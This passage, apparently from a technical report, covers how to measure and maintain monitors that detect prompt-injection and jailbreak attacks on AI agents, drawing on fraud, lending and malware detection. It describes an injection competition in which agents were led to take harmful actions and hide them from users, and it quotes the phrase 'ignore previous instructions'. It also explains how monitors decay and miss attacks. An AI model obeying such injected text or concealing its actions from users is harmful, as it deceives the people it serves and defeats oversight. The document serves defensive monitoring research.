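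| Months joined | Pooled, before | Pooled, after | Separate, before | Separate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 and August 2014 | 33% | 57% | 60% | 71% |
| October 2013 and September 2014 | 76% | 39% | 79% | 59% |
| November 2013 and August 2014 | 64% | 55% | 77% | 68% |

The separate classifiers do better than the pooled classifier in every month. In the second stream, they lose a quarter of their precision, while the pooled classifier loses almost half. The later paper used ten such streams. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that per-card precision fell by 7.7 percent for the combined system and 12.5 percent for a classifier that had only delayed labels.

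These figures are a rough guide to the effect of drift, because alert precision rises when there is more fraud to find, and the number of frauds varied a lot from month to month. That may be why both systems improved after the change in the first stream.

### Why the checked cases mislead

The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that the classifier flagged as possible fraud, so a classifier trained only on them learns little about ordinary purchases. Researchers call this selective labels, meaning that whether a case gets a label depends on the detector's output.

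The standard remedy is to give each labelled case a weight of

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

where s = 1 means that investigators checked the payment, x is its recorded features and y is whether it was fraud. A type of payment that investigators seldom check counts for more, which should restore the balance. When Dal Pozzolo tried this with a 15-day delay, precision fell by 2 to 3 points. Payments that look like fraud are the likeliest to be checked, so they get the smallest weights, and the classifier learns less from the cases that matter most for alerts. Reweighting did work in a control experiment by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, in which the labelled cases were a random selection of payments above €500.

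Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore requests to also check some ordinary payments, because each check takes time away from investigating a likely fraud.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate based on late labels is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model or the answer. It becomes biased when the model's decision, or the answer itself, affects which labels arrive. Waiting longer corrects an out-of-date estimate but does not remove this bias.

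### Loans that the lender refused

Lenders have both late and missing labels. They score applicants before granting a loan, and many also use behavioural scoring, which re-scores existing customers based on how they use their accounts. A default may come many months after either score, so a lender judging this year's model has to rely on last year's decisions. Lenders also have no labels for rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay or default.

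Reject inference is the practice of estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, treat it as a missing-data problem in which everything depends on why the outcomes are missing. The convenient case is

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

where a is whether the lender accepted the applicant, X is the recorded information and y is whether the applicant would default. The equation means that, among applicants with the same records, acceptance has no connection with repayment.

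Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. The lender accepts 60, of whom 6 default, and rejects 40. If the equation holds, about 4 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, for an overall rate of 10 percent. But perhaps loan officers rejected those 40 because they knew of court judgments that the records leave out. Then 20 of them might have defaulted, and the overall rate would be 26 percent. The lender's data are the same in both cases, so the lender can't use them to determine which is true.

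Each method of reject inference relies on an assumption about the missing labels. One labels the rejected applicants with a model trained on the accepted ones, which gives 10 percent here. Another, parcelling, lets the lender assume a higher default rate for rejected applicants than for accepted ones with the same score, and works if that rate is right. Reweighting fails where the lender rejected everybody, because there are no accepted applicants to reweight. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) concluded more generally that knowing the rejected applicants' characteristics doesn't help unless the lender makes a further assumption.

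The missing information has to come from new outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, which let them test their methods on the full range of applicants. Reject inference improved the scoring models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful, because testing a model only on accepted applicants makes it look too good. Using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 percent. The correction requires a prior estimate of how many rejected applicants would default.

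When a monitor blocks an agent's action, the platform never sees the consequences, just as a lender that rejects an applicant never sees whether they would have repaid. Unlike the lender, the platform can rerun the conversation with dummy tools to see what the agent would have done next. Conversations that the monitor let through are harder to label.

### What replaces the cardholder's complaint

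The user of an agent mostly sees its final reply instead of a statement, and an attacker can try to control that reply too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which controlling the reply was part of the task. Participants wrote hostile text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read. A program checked whether the agent then carried out a specified harmful action, and a language model judged whether its reply revealed the attack. In one scenario, the user asked for a five-star product review, and the attacker's goal was to make the agent post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted the five-star one.

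The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, but 7 checked only the action. The organisers' summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), gives concealment as a requirement for every attack.

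These rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked for the vendors' filters to be switched off. A more useful figure for labels is how often the reply also passed the judge when the agent took the harmful action. This was about 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 42 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

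So for between a quarter and a half of the harmful actions on these models, an attentive reader of the reply would have had little or nothing to report. Real users are probably less attentive than the judge. But the participants had to hide their attacks to win, and many real attackers may not bother. Most agents also show a log of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

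Some victims will discover the harm later without recognising it as an attack. For example, an attack might cause an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A user who misses the deadline may well conclude that they overlooked the email.

A platform that assumes unflagged conversations are harmless unless someone reports them would therefore badly overestimate its monitor's detection rate. Suppose that 100 conversations a day contain an attack that will succeed unless the monitor catches it, and that the monitor catches 90. Of the 10 victims, 4 see no sign of the attack, and one in ten of the others reports it. The platform learns of 90.6 attacks a day on average and calculates a detection rate of 99 percent. If the true rate then falls from 90 to 50 percent, the platform learns of 53 attacks, 50 of which the monitor caught, and the calculated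 rate falls only to 94 percent.

Without complaints, the platform is like a bank that has only its investigators' labels. In Dal Pozzolo's results, alert precision was 8 to 10 percentage points lower with those labels alone than when the bank also had labels from customer complaints. The loss would probably be greater for agents, because the bank's investigators could find and confirm fraud fairly easily. About one card payment in 500 was fraudulent, which was common enough for 100 checks of alerts a day to find around 60 frauds, and a phone call to the cardholder usually settled each case.

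### Random audits

Reviewers can find missed attacks directly by reading conversations chosen at random, regardless of whether the monitor flagged them. Such a sample has no selection bias, but attacks are rare, so reviewers must read many conversations to find a few.

Auditing 1,000 conversations a day at two minutes each takes about four full-time reviewers. If one conversation in 100,000 contains an attack, they will find one attack every 100 days on average, and they have a 3 percent chance of finding none in a year.

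Measuring the detection rate is even harder, because it depends on the attacks that the monitor missed. A monitor that catches 90 percent of attacks misses one per million conversations, and the audit would find a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. If the detection rate fell to 50 percent, the audit would find one about every 200 days, so it would take years to tell the two rates apart.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for an attack, they will report one false attack a day, or 100 for each real one. A second reviewer can correct many of these errors, but nobody will correct a reviewer who reads a well-hidden attack and judges it harmless.

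Random audits can rule out a large attack that the monitor has missed completely. If a new technique appeared in one conversation in 1,000, which would be 10,000 attacks a day on a platform with ten million daily conversations, the audit would have a 95 percent chance of including an example within three days.

### Audits weighted by risk

An auditor can find more attacks by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. If the auditor selects conversation i with probability pᵢ, each attack found there counts as 1/pᵢ attacks. The estimate is right on average as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

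The US tax authority uses this approach. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes its research audits, a weighted sample of tax returns used to estimate total non-compliance and to train the model that picks returns for ordinary enforcement audits. In the 2006 sample of 13,403 returns, the unweighted average correction was $2,258, more than twice the $964 average after weighting the sample to represent all 133 million returns. The authority never uses the enforcement audits for the estimate or to retrain the model. A platform could similarly give its audits to a separate team, which would also keep them from competing with urgent alerts.

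Suppose the platform has 10 million conversations and 100 attacks a day, and 80 of the attacks are in the 5 percent of conversations where the agent reads outside content and then sends, pays or deletes something. If 900 of the 1,000 daily audits go to this group, reviewers find an attack about once a week, compared with once every 100 days if they sample all conversations at random. If the monitor catches 90 percent of attacks in both groups, reviewers find an attack the monitor missed about every 69 days.

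The drawback is that the remaining 100 audits would find an attack in the other 95 percent of conversations only about once in 13 years. Because each of those audits represents 95,000 conversations, finding an attack would raise that day's estimate by 95,000 attacks. Risk weighting therefore works poorly against attacks that look routine, which the monitor is also most likely to miss.

### Planted attacks and incident reports

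A platform can also plant attacks, for instance by putting hidden instructions on a test page and sending an agent with a test account to read it, so it knows the correct label immediately. If the monitor flags 900 of 1,000 planted attacks, its detection rate on attacks of that kind is 90 percent, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Planting a few attacks among the cases that reviewers audit also shows how often reviewers miss one.

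But the answer depends on which attacks the platform plants. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. That experiment tested agents, but a monitor could also look strong if the planted attacks were weak. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly. Planted attacks also don't measure how many real attacks there are.

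Incident reports come from users, outside security researchers, and businesses that receive a suspicious email or payment from an agent. They can reveal techniques that nobody at the platform has thought of. A single report of a poisoned page can also yield many labels, because the platform can search its logs for every agent that read the page. Attacks that leave no visible trace go unreported, as do losses too small to be worth a complaint. The number of reports depends on how easy reporting is and whether victims expect a refund, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks.

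For the platform in the example, the table shows what each method would record if the detection rate fell from 90 to 50 percent.

| Method | At 90 percent | At 50 percent | What it fails to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random audits a day | One missed attack every 1,000 days | One every 200 days | Almost any change while attacks are this rare |
| 1,000 audits a day, weighted by risk | One missed attack every 69 days | One every 14 days | Attacks in conversations that look safe |
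| 100 planted attacks a day | 90 flagged | 50 flagged if they use the attackers' new technique, still 90 if not | The number of real attacks, and techniques that nobody planted |
| Incident reports | 3 every five days | 3 a day | Concealed attacks and unreported losses |

Only the last two would show the fall within weeks, and planted attacks would do so only if the platform already knew the new technique. It is therefore worth finding ways to get more reports. The platform could give users a short list, like a card statement, of every payment, every message to a new recipient and every deleted file. As with confirmation requests, it would have to compile the list from the tool calls themselves. Many users wouldn't read the list, and it wouldn't expose an attack that works through text alone.

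## How detectors decay as traffic changes, and what retraining recovers

A monitor can catch a smaller share of attacks over time even if no attacker knows it exists, because users give their agents new jobs, attack techniques become more or less common, and the platform replaces the model the agent runs on. Researchers call these changes drift. A platform may not notice the decline for months because it rarely learns which attacks the monitor missed. Attackers who study a detector can probably make it decay faster, so it is safest to treat decay measured without such attackers as a minimum.

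### Changes in use, in attacks and in their number

Suppose a monitor flags every conversation that scores at least θ. Then

detection rate = P(score ≥ θ | attack)

false-positive rate = P(score ≥ θ | harmless)

If the monitor and its threshold stay fixed, the detection rate changes only when attacks look different, and the false-positive rate changes only when harmless conversations look different. A change in the base rate of attacks alters neither rate.

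| What changes | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use | Stays the same | Rises or falls | Falls if false alarms rise |
| Mix of attacks | Rises or falls | Stays the same | Follows the detection rate |
| Number of attacks | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises with the number of attacks |

Harmless use changes, for example, during tax season, when more agents read bank statements and then email an accountant. A detector that counts the turns between a sensitive read and an outside message will then raise more false alarms.

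When the mix of attacks changes, a monitor's overall detection rate can fall even if its detection rate for each attack family stays the same. Suppose it catches 95 percent of an old family and 40 percent of a new one. If the new family grows from 2 to 30 percent of attacks, the overall rate falls from 94 to 79 percent.

A change in the number of attacks mainly affects scores that a platform reads as probabilities. If attacks become ten times as common, a conversation that the monitor scores at 1 percent has about a 9 percent chance of being an attack. A platform that ranks alerts by expected loss would then underestimate that loss.

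The effects become linked once somebody responds to them. If a change in harmless use overfills the alert queue, the obvious remedy is to raise the alert threshold, which lowers the detection rate.

Fraud researchers divide the subject differently. Lucas and Jurgovsky distinguish covariate shift, a change in the inputs such as a seasonal change in honest shopping, from prior shift, a change in the share of payments that are fraudulent. Concept drift is a change in how likely a given kind of payment is to be fraud, perhaps because thieves have switched methods. These categories can overlap. If more honest users start emailing spreadsheets, the inputs change, and an emailed spreadsheet also becomes weaker evidence of theft.

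The survey also describes a way to measure drift without fraud labels. Researchers trained a classifier to tell which of two days a card payment came from. The more accurate it was, the more the two days differed. Working weekdays resembled each other, as did Sundays and public holidays, and Fridays and Saturdays. Agent traffic probably also varies with the calendar, so a threshold set in a quiet week may produce too many false alarms in a busy one.

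### Changes that the platform makes itself

Sometimes a measurement changes while the underlying risk stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), gives an example from lending. A scorecard counts several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everybody's record for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each record. Every customer now looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. A software update that makes an agent read two extra files per task would similarly raise its tool-risk total.

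Updating the agent's model may be worse for detectors that use the model's hidden states, such as linear probes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a platform that monitored only average confidence could have missed the failure. The classifier was more than 80 percent confident in 72 percent of its mistakes.

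Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift, and the disturbance was probably larger than the 1 to 2 percent they describe. By their formula, random noise of 0.028 in each of roughly 900 dimensions adds up to a length of about 0.8, compared with a length of 1 for the embedding itself. A real update might move the embeddings much less, or differently.

The advice to retrain the classifier with every model update is still sensible, and it is easier to follow than most advice about drift because the platform's operators know when the update will happen. They can run stored, labelled conversations through the new model beforehand to see whether the probe still works.

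### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most detailed measurement of slow detector decay in this field is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbot jailbreaks. The paper assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Archived copies of the site provided 76 templates and their vote counts, but not how often people used them, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage by drawing ten templates for each day. On average, half of the draws favoured templates with many votes, to represent novices who pick well-known templates, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly, to represent experienced users who follow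 trends. Piet and colleagues took another 900 jailbreaks from sources such as Reddit and Discord after checking them by hand. They added a harmful request to any template that lacked one.

A three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent.

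The detector probably missed new templates at a higher rate than the average. Many of the draws favoured templates with high total votes, so popular older templates that the detector had already learned kept appearing alongside newer ones.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues then tried self-training, in which a detector learns from its own verdicts:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector trains on them.
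2. The detector classifies the next week's prompts.
3. Those prompts join the training set, with the detector's verdicts as their labels.
4. The detector retrains on everything collected so far and classifies the following week.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can work when attacks change slowly, even though it seems circular. For example, a new jailbreak may combine a familiar opening with an unfamiliar ending. The detector flags it because of the opening, and the next version learns that the ending is suspicious too. That version can then catch a later jailbreak that uses only the ending.

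The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the nine months.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, weekly self-training cut the miss rate from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent without any human labels after the first month. Labelling every prompt by hand would not have lowered the miss rate further. The false-positive rate is uncertain because 0.1 percent amounts to fewer than 20 false alarms in the whole dataset.

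Self-training did much worse when Piet and colleagues changed the conditions. The next table shows the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Conditions | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
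| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, retraining only on the most uncertain half | 98.0% | 97.8% | Not tested |
| One month, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, Llama frozen except for a final classifier | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In five of the seven rows, the self-trained detector caught fewer jailbreaks than a fixed detector that was never retrained. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the fixed detector's result has a margin of 2 points and most of the variants ran only once. With one week of human labels and a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, weekly self-training still caught more jailbreaks than the fixed detector (97.3 versus 95.5 percent). But the gap between training on a detector's own labels and training on true labels is much larger in the difficult cases, and true labels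 worked in every case where Piet and colleagues tried them.

Retraining a detector only on the prompts it is uncertain about is a reasonable way to save work if people label those prompts. If the detector's own labels are used instead, this method selects the prompts it is most likely to have labelled wrongly.

The detector in the last row is a small classifier trained on top of a frozen model. Retraining it on true labels made it close to perfect, but retraining it on its own labels made it slightly worse. That is worrying for platforms that use linear probes, which are trained the same way.

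The base rate of attacks is a bigger obstacle. The dataset has one jailbreak for every five harmless queries, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, nearly every prompt the detector flags is an attack. On the earlier example platform, with 100 attacks among ten million conversations a day, more than 99 percent of alerts at the same false-positive rate would be false, and each would enter the training data labelled as an attack. The platform would need a much stricter threshold for training labels than for alerts, or a stronger model to check the labels before training.

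Self-training can also cause a detector to keep missing an attack. If the detector labels a new technique "harmless", the next version trains on examples with that label.

### Testing whether a suspected jailbreak works

To find techniques unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that ignores wording and checks what a prompt does. They call it active monitoring:

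1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's reply, and only prompts with a harmful reply go further.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system flags the template.

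Counting types of harm rather than harmful replies avoids a common false alarm. The test model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one, which is still in the text. All ten replies are then harmful, but they count as only one type of harm.

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, active monitoring caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5 percent of all jailbreaks, which is worse than self-training. It did better on AutoDAN and GCG prompts, two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the training data. Among those that drew harmful replies, it caught 51 percent of AutoDAN prompts and 79 percent of GCG prompts, compared with 10 and 14 percent for the self-trained detector.

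Piet and colleagues see the method as a way to show analysts possible new techniques. Analysts could then add confirmed examples to the training set. They consider its false-positive rate too high for automatic retraining. Some false positives were plainly harmful requests that the test model answered without a jailbreak.

A platform could adapt the idea to injections by taking suspicious text from a web page, replacing the attacker's goal with another one and seeing whether a test agent with dummy tools obeys. This should work for generic templates such as "ignore previous instructions". It would work poorly for the $3 developer key, because that attack is a plausible story about one particular purchase. Decomposition attacks have no single piece of text to test.

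These results come from a fairly easy setting. The data are from 2023, when many people copied jailbreaks from a popular website. Each attack fits into one message, and Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks designed for a single harmful request. They assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. Agents, by contrast, read outside content and act over many turns, and there is no comparable public record of how injections against them have changed month by month. The 5.5 percent miss rate is therefore weak evidence about how fast an agent monitor would decay.

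### Malware detectors and the false-alarm rate

Malware researchers have longer experience with attack data that records dates. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used BODMAS, a public dataset for Windows malware detection whose samples have dates and family names. He trained a classifier on three months of data, set the threshold for a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, and tested it on each of the next eleven months. He also tested a version that he retrained every month. The table shows six of the eleven test months.

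| Month | Malware caught, fixed | False positives, fixed | Share of malware from new families | New families caught, fixed | Malware caught, retrained | False positives, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 70% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% | 78% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 2.3% | 75% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
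| May 2020 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 11.9% | 96% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 18.1% | 94% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 11.7% | 89% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

The fixed classifier's AUC never fell below 0.9986, but in February its threshold produced six times as many false alarms as intended. Someone monitoring only the AUC would have missed this increase. On a platform with ten million conversations a day, the same change would raise false alarms from 10,000 to 62,000 a day.

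AUC misses this because it averages over all thresholds. If half a percent of harmless files suddenly scored higher than every piece of malware, the AUC would fall by at most 0.005. Canale recommends monitoring both the AUC and the number of alerts the threshold produces. Counting alerts is practical for an agent platform because it needs no labels. When attacks are rare, nearly all alerts are false, so their number closely follows the false-positive rate.

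Malware from new families grew from 1.3 percent of all malware in November to 18 percent in July, but the classifier still caught 94 percent of it that month. New families accounted for less than a third of July's misses, and the rest came from families in the classifier's training data. New malware evidently resembled old malware in the features that the classifier used. It is unclear whether new manipulation techniques will resemble old ones as closely.

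Monthly retraining cut the miss rate from 3.8 percent to 0.5 percent in July and September. It didn't prevent January's false alarms, probably because the earlier training data lacked the harmless programs that caused them. In February the retrained classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.03 percent, but it caught 95.9 percent of malware, compared with 98.6 percent for the fixed classifier. Much of that difference may be because the retrained classifier effectively applied a stricter threshold, since the fixed one raised about twenty times as many false alarms.

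### Nine years of domain names

Detectors of malicious domain names decayed more, though over years instead of months. Some malware contacts its operators through domain names that an algorithm generates daily, so defenders can't rely on blocking a fixed list. Detectors try to recognise these names by their spelling. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected malicious names and popular harmless ones from 2017 to 2025, trained detectors on the first three years and tested them on each later year without retraining. The detector they developed is also called DRIFT.

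| Detector | False positives 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Missed 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 3.3% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Endgame (2016) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| MIT (2016) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 19.2% | 19.3% |

False positives roughly tripled for most detectors, mainly because harmless names had changed. Lee and colleagues' examples of false alarms include "hexieshaanxi", a legitimate Chinese name, and "jgpnis", an abbreviation for the public transport company of Niš, Serbia. The Llama detector performed poorly from the start and hardly drifted.

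Part of the rise, most of which happened between 2023 and 2024, may come from changes in how the data was collected. One of the two lists of harmless names ended in 2022, and the collection added about 15.6 million harmless entries in 2022 but fewer than 2 million in 2024. The number of malicious families in the data also jumped from 81 to 148 in 2024, which looks more like a change in the archive than criminals suddenly creating many more families.

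New families were harder to catch here than in the malware data. DRIFT missed 14 percent of names from families absent from its training data, compared with 5 percent of malicious names overall.

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of updating four of the detectors once a year. One trained a new model from scratch on all the data so far. The other trained the existing model for one pass over only the latest year's data. Both helped, and the second, lighter update generally did better. Emphasising recent data may therefore work well when drift is steady, but both methods need correct labels for the year just ended. Detectors trained on more recent data also began to degrade within a year or two.

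Card-fraud systems often retrain on a sliding window of recent payments for the same reason. Discarding old data makes detection worse if old attacks return, and Lucas and Jurgovsky mention a system that stored outdated classifiers in case they became useful again. It would be wise to keep examples of old injections against agents, because people copy known templates and a poisoned page can stay online for years.

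### What the distribution of scores can reveal

Lenders have a routine check for drift that works before any outcomes arrive. A bank can see immediately whether this month's customers look like those in the data behind its scorecard. The usual measure is the population stability index. The bank divides scores into bands and compares the share of customers in each band:

index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

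Here e is the expected share, from when the bank built the model, and a is the actual share now. By a rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues cite, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one.

Suppose a conversation monitor sorts traffic into three bands that originally hold 90, 8 and 2 percent of conversations. Some months later, they hold 85, 11 and 4 percent.

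| Band | Expected | Actual | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 90% | 85% | −0.05 | −0.057 | 0.003 |
| Medium risk | 8% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.318 | 0.010 |
| High risk | 2% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.014 |
| Index | | | | | 0.026 |

By the rule of thumb, this traffic is stable, even though the top band has doubled. If the monitor raises an alert for every conversation in that band, the number of alerts has doubled too. If the top band grew only by taking traffic from the bottom one, it would have to reach about 8.5 percent of traffic before the index reached 0.1.

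Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the rule ignores both the number of customers and the number of bands. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, are too sensitive with large samples. In the paper's example, a standard test rejects stability when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 percent, a change that hardly matters. The paper describes an alternative that compares the largest relative change in any band with a limit that the bank chooses. In the table above, the largest change is 100 percent, in the top band, so any sensible limit would catch it. However, minor fluctuations in very small bands can also set off the alarm.

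Checking the individual features also helps. If one feature makes customers look riskier and another makes them look safer, the scores may stay the same while the population changes a lot.

None of these measures would detect a complete replacement of the attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose 90 of the example platform's 100 daily attacks score in the top band, and attackers then switch to a technique that always scores in the lowest band. The monitor's detection rate falls from 90 percent to zero, but the top band only shrinks from 200,000 conversations to 199,910, and the index is about 0.000000004. Random variation alone would typically change that band by more than 400 conversations from one day to the next.

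The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive, but it doesn't solve the problem. It compares two sets of scores without using bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of conversations at or below that score in each set, then reports the largest difference. If attacks make up a share π of traffic, replacing all of them can change this difference by at most π. With one attack in 100,000 conversations, a standard test would need roughly 18 billion conversations to detect a change that small. That is about five years of the platform's traffic, and harmless use would have to stay exactly the same throughout.

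*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used this statistic to monitor the scores of four safety classifiers. In 87 percent of test runs, it raised an alarm after a change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, which is far more drastic than a new technique appearing among rare attacks. Leong notes that the test detects a change in scores but doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate. On traffic as varied as a real platform's, false drift alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the threshold was reset on representative traffic.

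Changes in the mix of attacks are easier to detect in a stream of mostly attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) scores how typical prompts are of each known jailbreak source, and looks for a new source across the whole stream instead of judging each prompt separately. A platform could apply a similar method to confirmed attacks, but it would detect only new techniques that its monitor, reviewers or users had caught at least once.

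Even the daily number of alerts is more informative than the scores of all traffic. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, the platform gets about 1,090 alerts a day, 90 of them real. If all the attackers switched to a new technique that the monitor can't detect, the number would fall to about 1,000, while random variation is only about 33 alerts a day. The drop would show within a few days if harmless traffic were steady, but a weekend could easily change the number by as much. If attackers added the new technique and kept using the old ones as often, the number wouldn't fall.

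## How attackers respond to being monitored

When attackers drop a technique because a monitor catches it, the monitor becomes less effective. Researchers call this adversarial drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three differences from ordinary drift: only the malicious cases change, they change in response to the particular detector in use, and the change matters only if it makes that detector perform worse.

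Ordinary drift, such as the changes that come with tax season each year, is partly predictable and happens whether or not a platform has a monitor. Adversarial drift may be close to zero while the monitor doesn't hinder attackers, then become fast once it does.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how fraudsters adapt, from the perspective of the fraud department at the travel site Booking.com. When an attempt fails, fraudsters modify it until it succeeds. They then send more of what gets through and less of what doesn't, so fraudulent traffic usually changes gradually, whereas a company's changes to its own website tend to alter traffic all at once. This difference could help a defender tell the two apart, but Tax and colleagues say the field still needs methods for doing so.

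### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the problem as a game between a spammer and a mail filter. The filter gives each message a score:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(ordinary)) + Σ ln(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ordinary))

Here xᵢ records whether word i appears in the message. Words that are more common in spam raise the score, words that are more common in ordinary mail lower it, and the filter flags any message above a threshold. The game then has four steps:

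1. The defender trains the filter on mail that nobody has disguised.
2. For each message that the filter would flag, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through.
3. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than the message would earn, and otherwise leaves the message alone.
4. The defender works out which messages the spammer would have changed, and into what, and corrects the filter's probabilities.

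For step 4, the defender needs the probability that a piece of spam arrives looking like message x′. This is the total probability of all the original messages that the spammer would leave as x′ or turn into it:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer sends as x′

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 ordinary messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each word changed, so changing more than about 20 words was not worthwhile. The table gives the results when the defender's penalty for flagging an ordinary message was ten times the penalty for missing spam.

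| Spammer | Filter | Spam missed, out of 481 | Ordinary mail flagged, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Standard | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Standard | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Corrected for the spammer's changes | 93 | 0 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Standard | 408 | 2 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Corrected for the spammer's changes | 164 | 1 |

The standard filter went from catching 80 percent of spam to catching none, and the correction restored its performance when the spammer could only add words. Dalvi and colleagues point out that retraining for ordinary drift would not have restored it, because such retraining treats the change in spam as independent of the filter.

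The recovery depends on the generous assumptions that the defender knew the spammer's costs and method exactly and that the spammer did not account for the correction. It also assumes that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter keep responding to each other, the two never settled into fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words looked innocent again, the spammer went back to using them. Tax and colleagues report something similar in e-commerce, where fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the company still catches them.

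### A numerical example for agents

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack on an agent earns the attacker $20 if it gets through. The monitor catches the attack in its original form, but the attacker can disguise it in three ways.

| Disguise | Cost to the attacker | Profit if it works |
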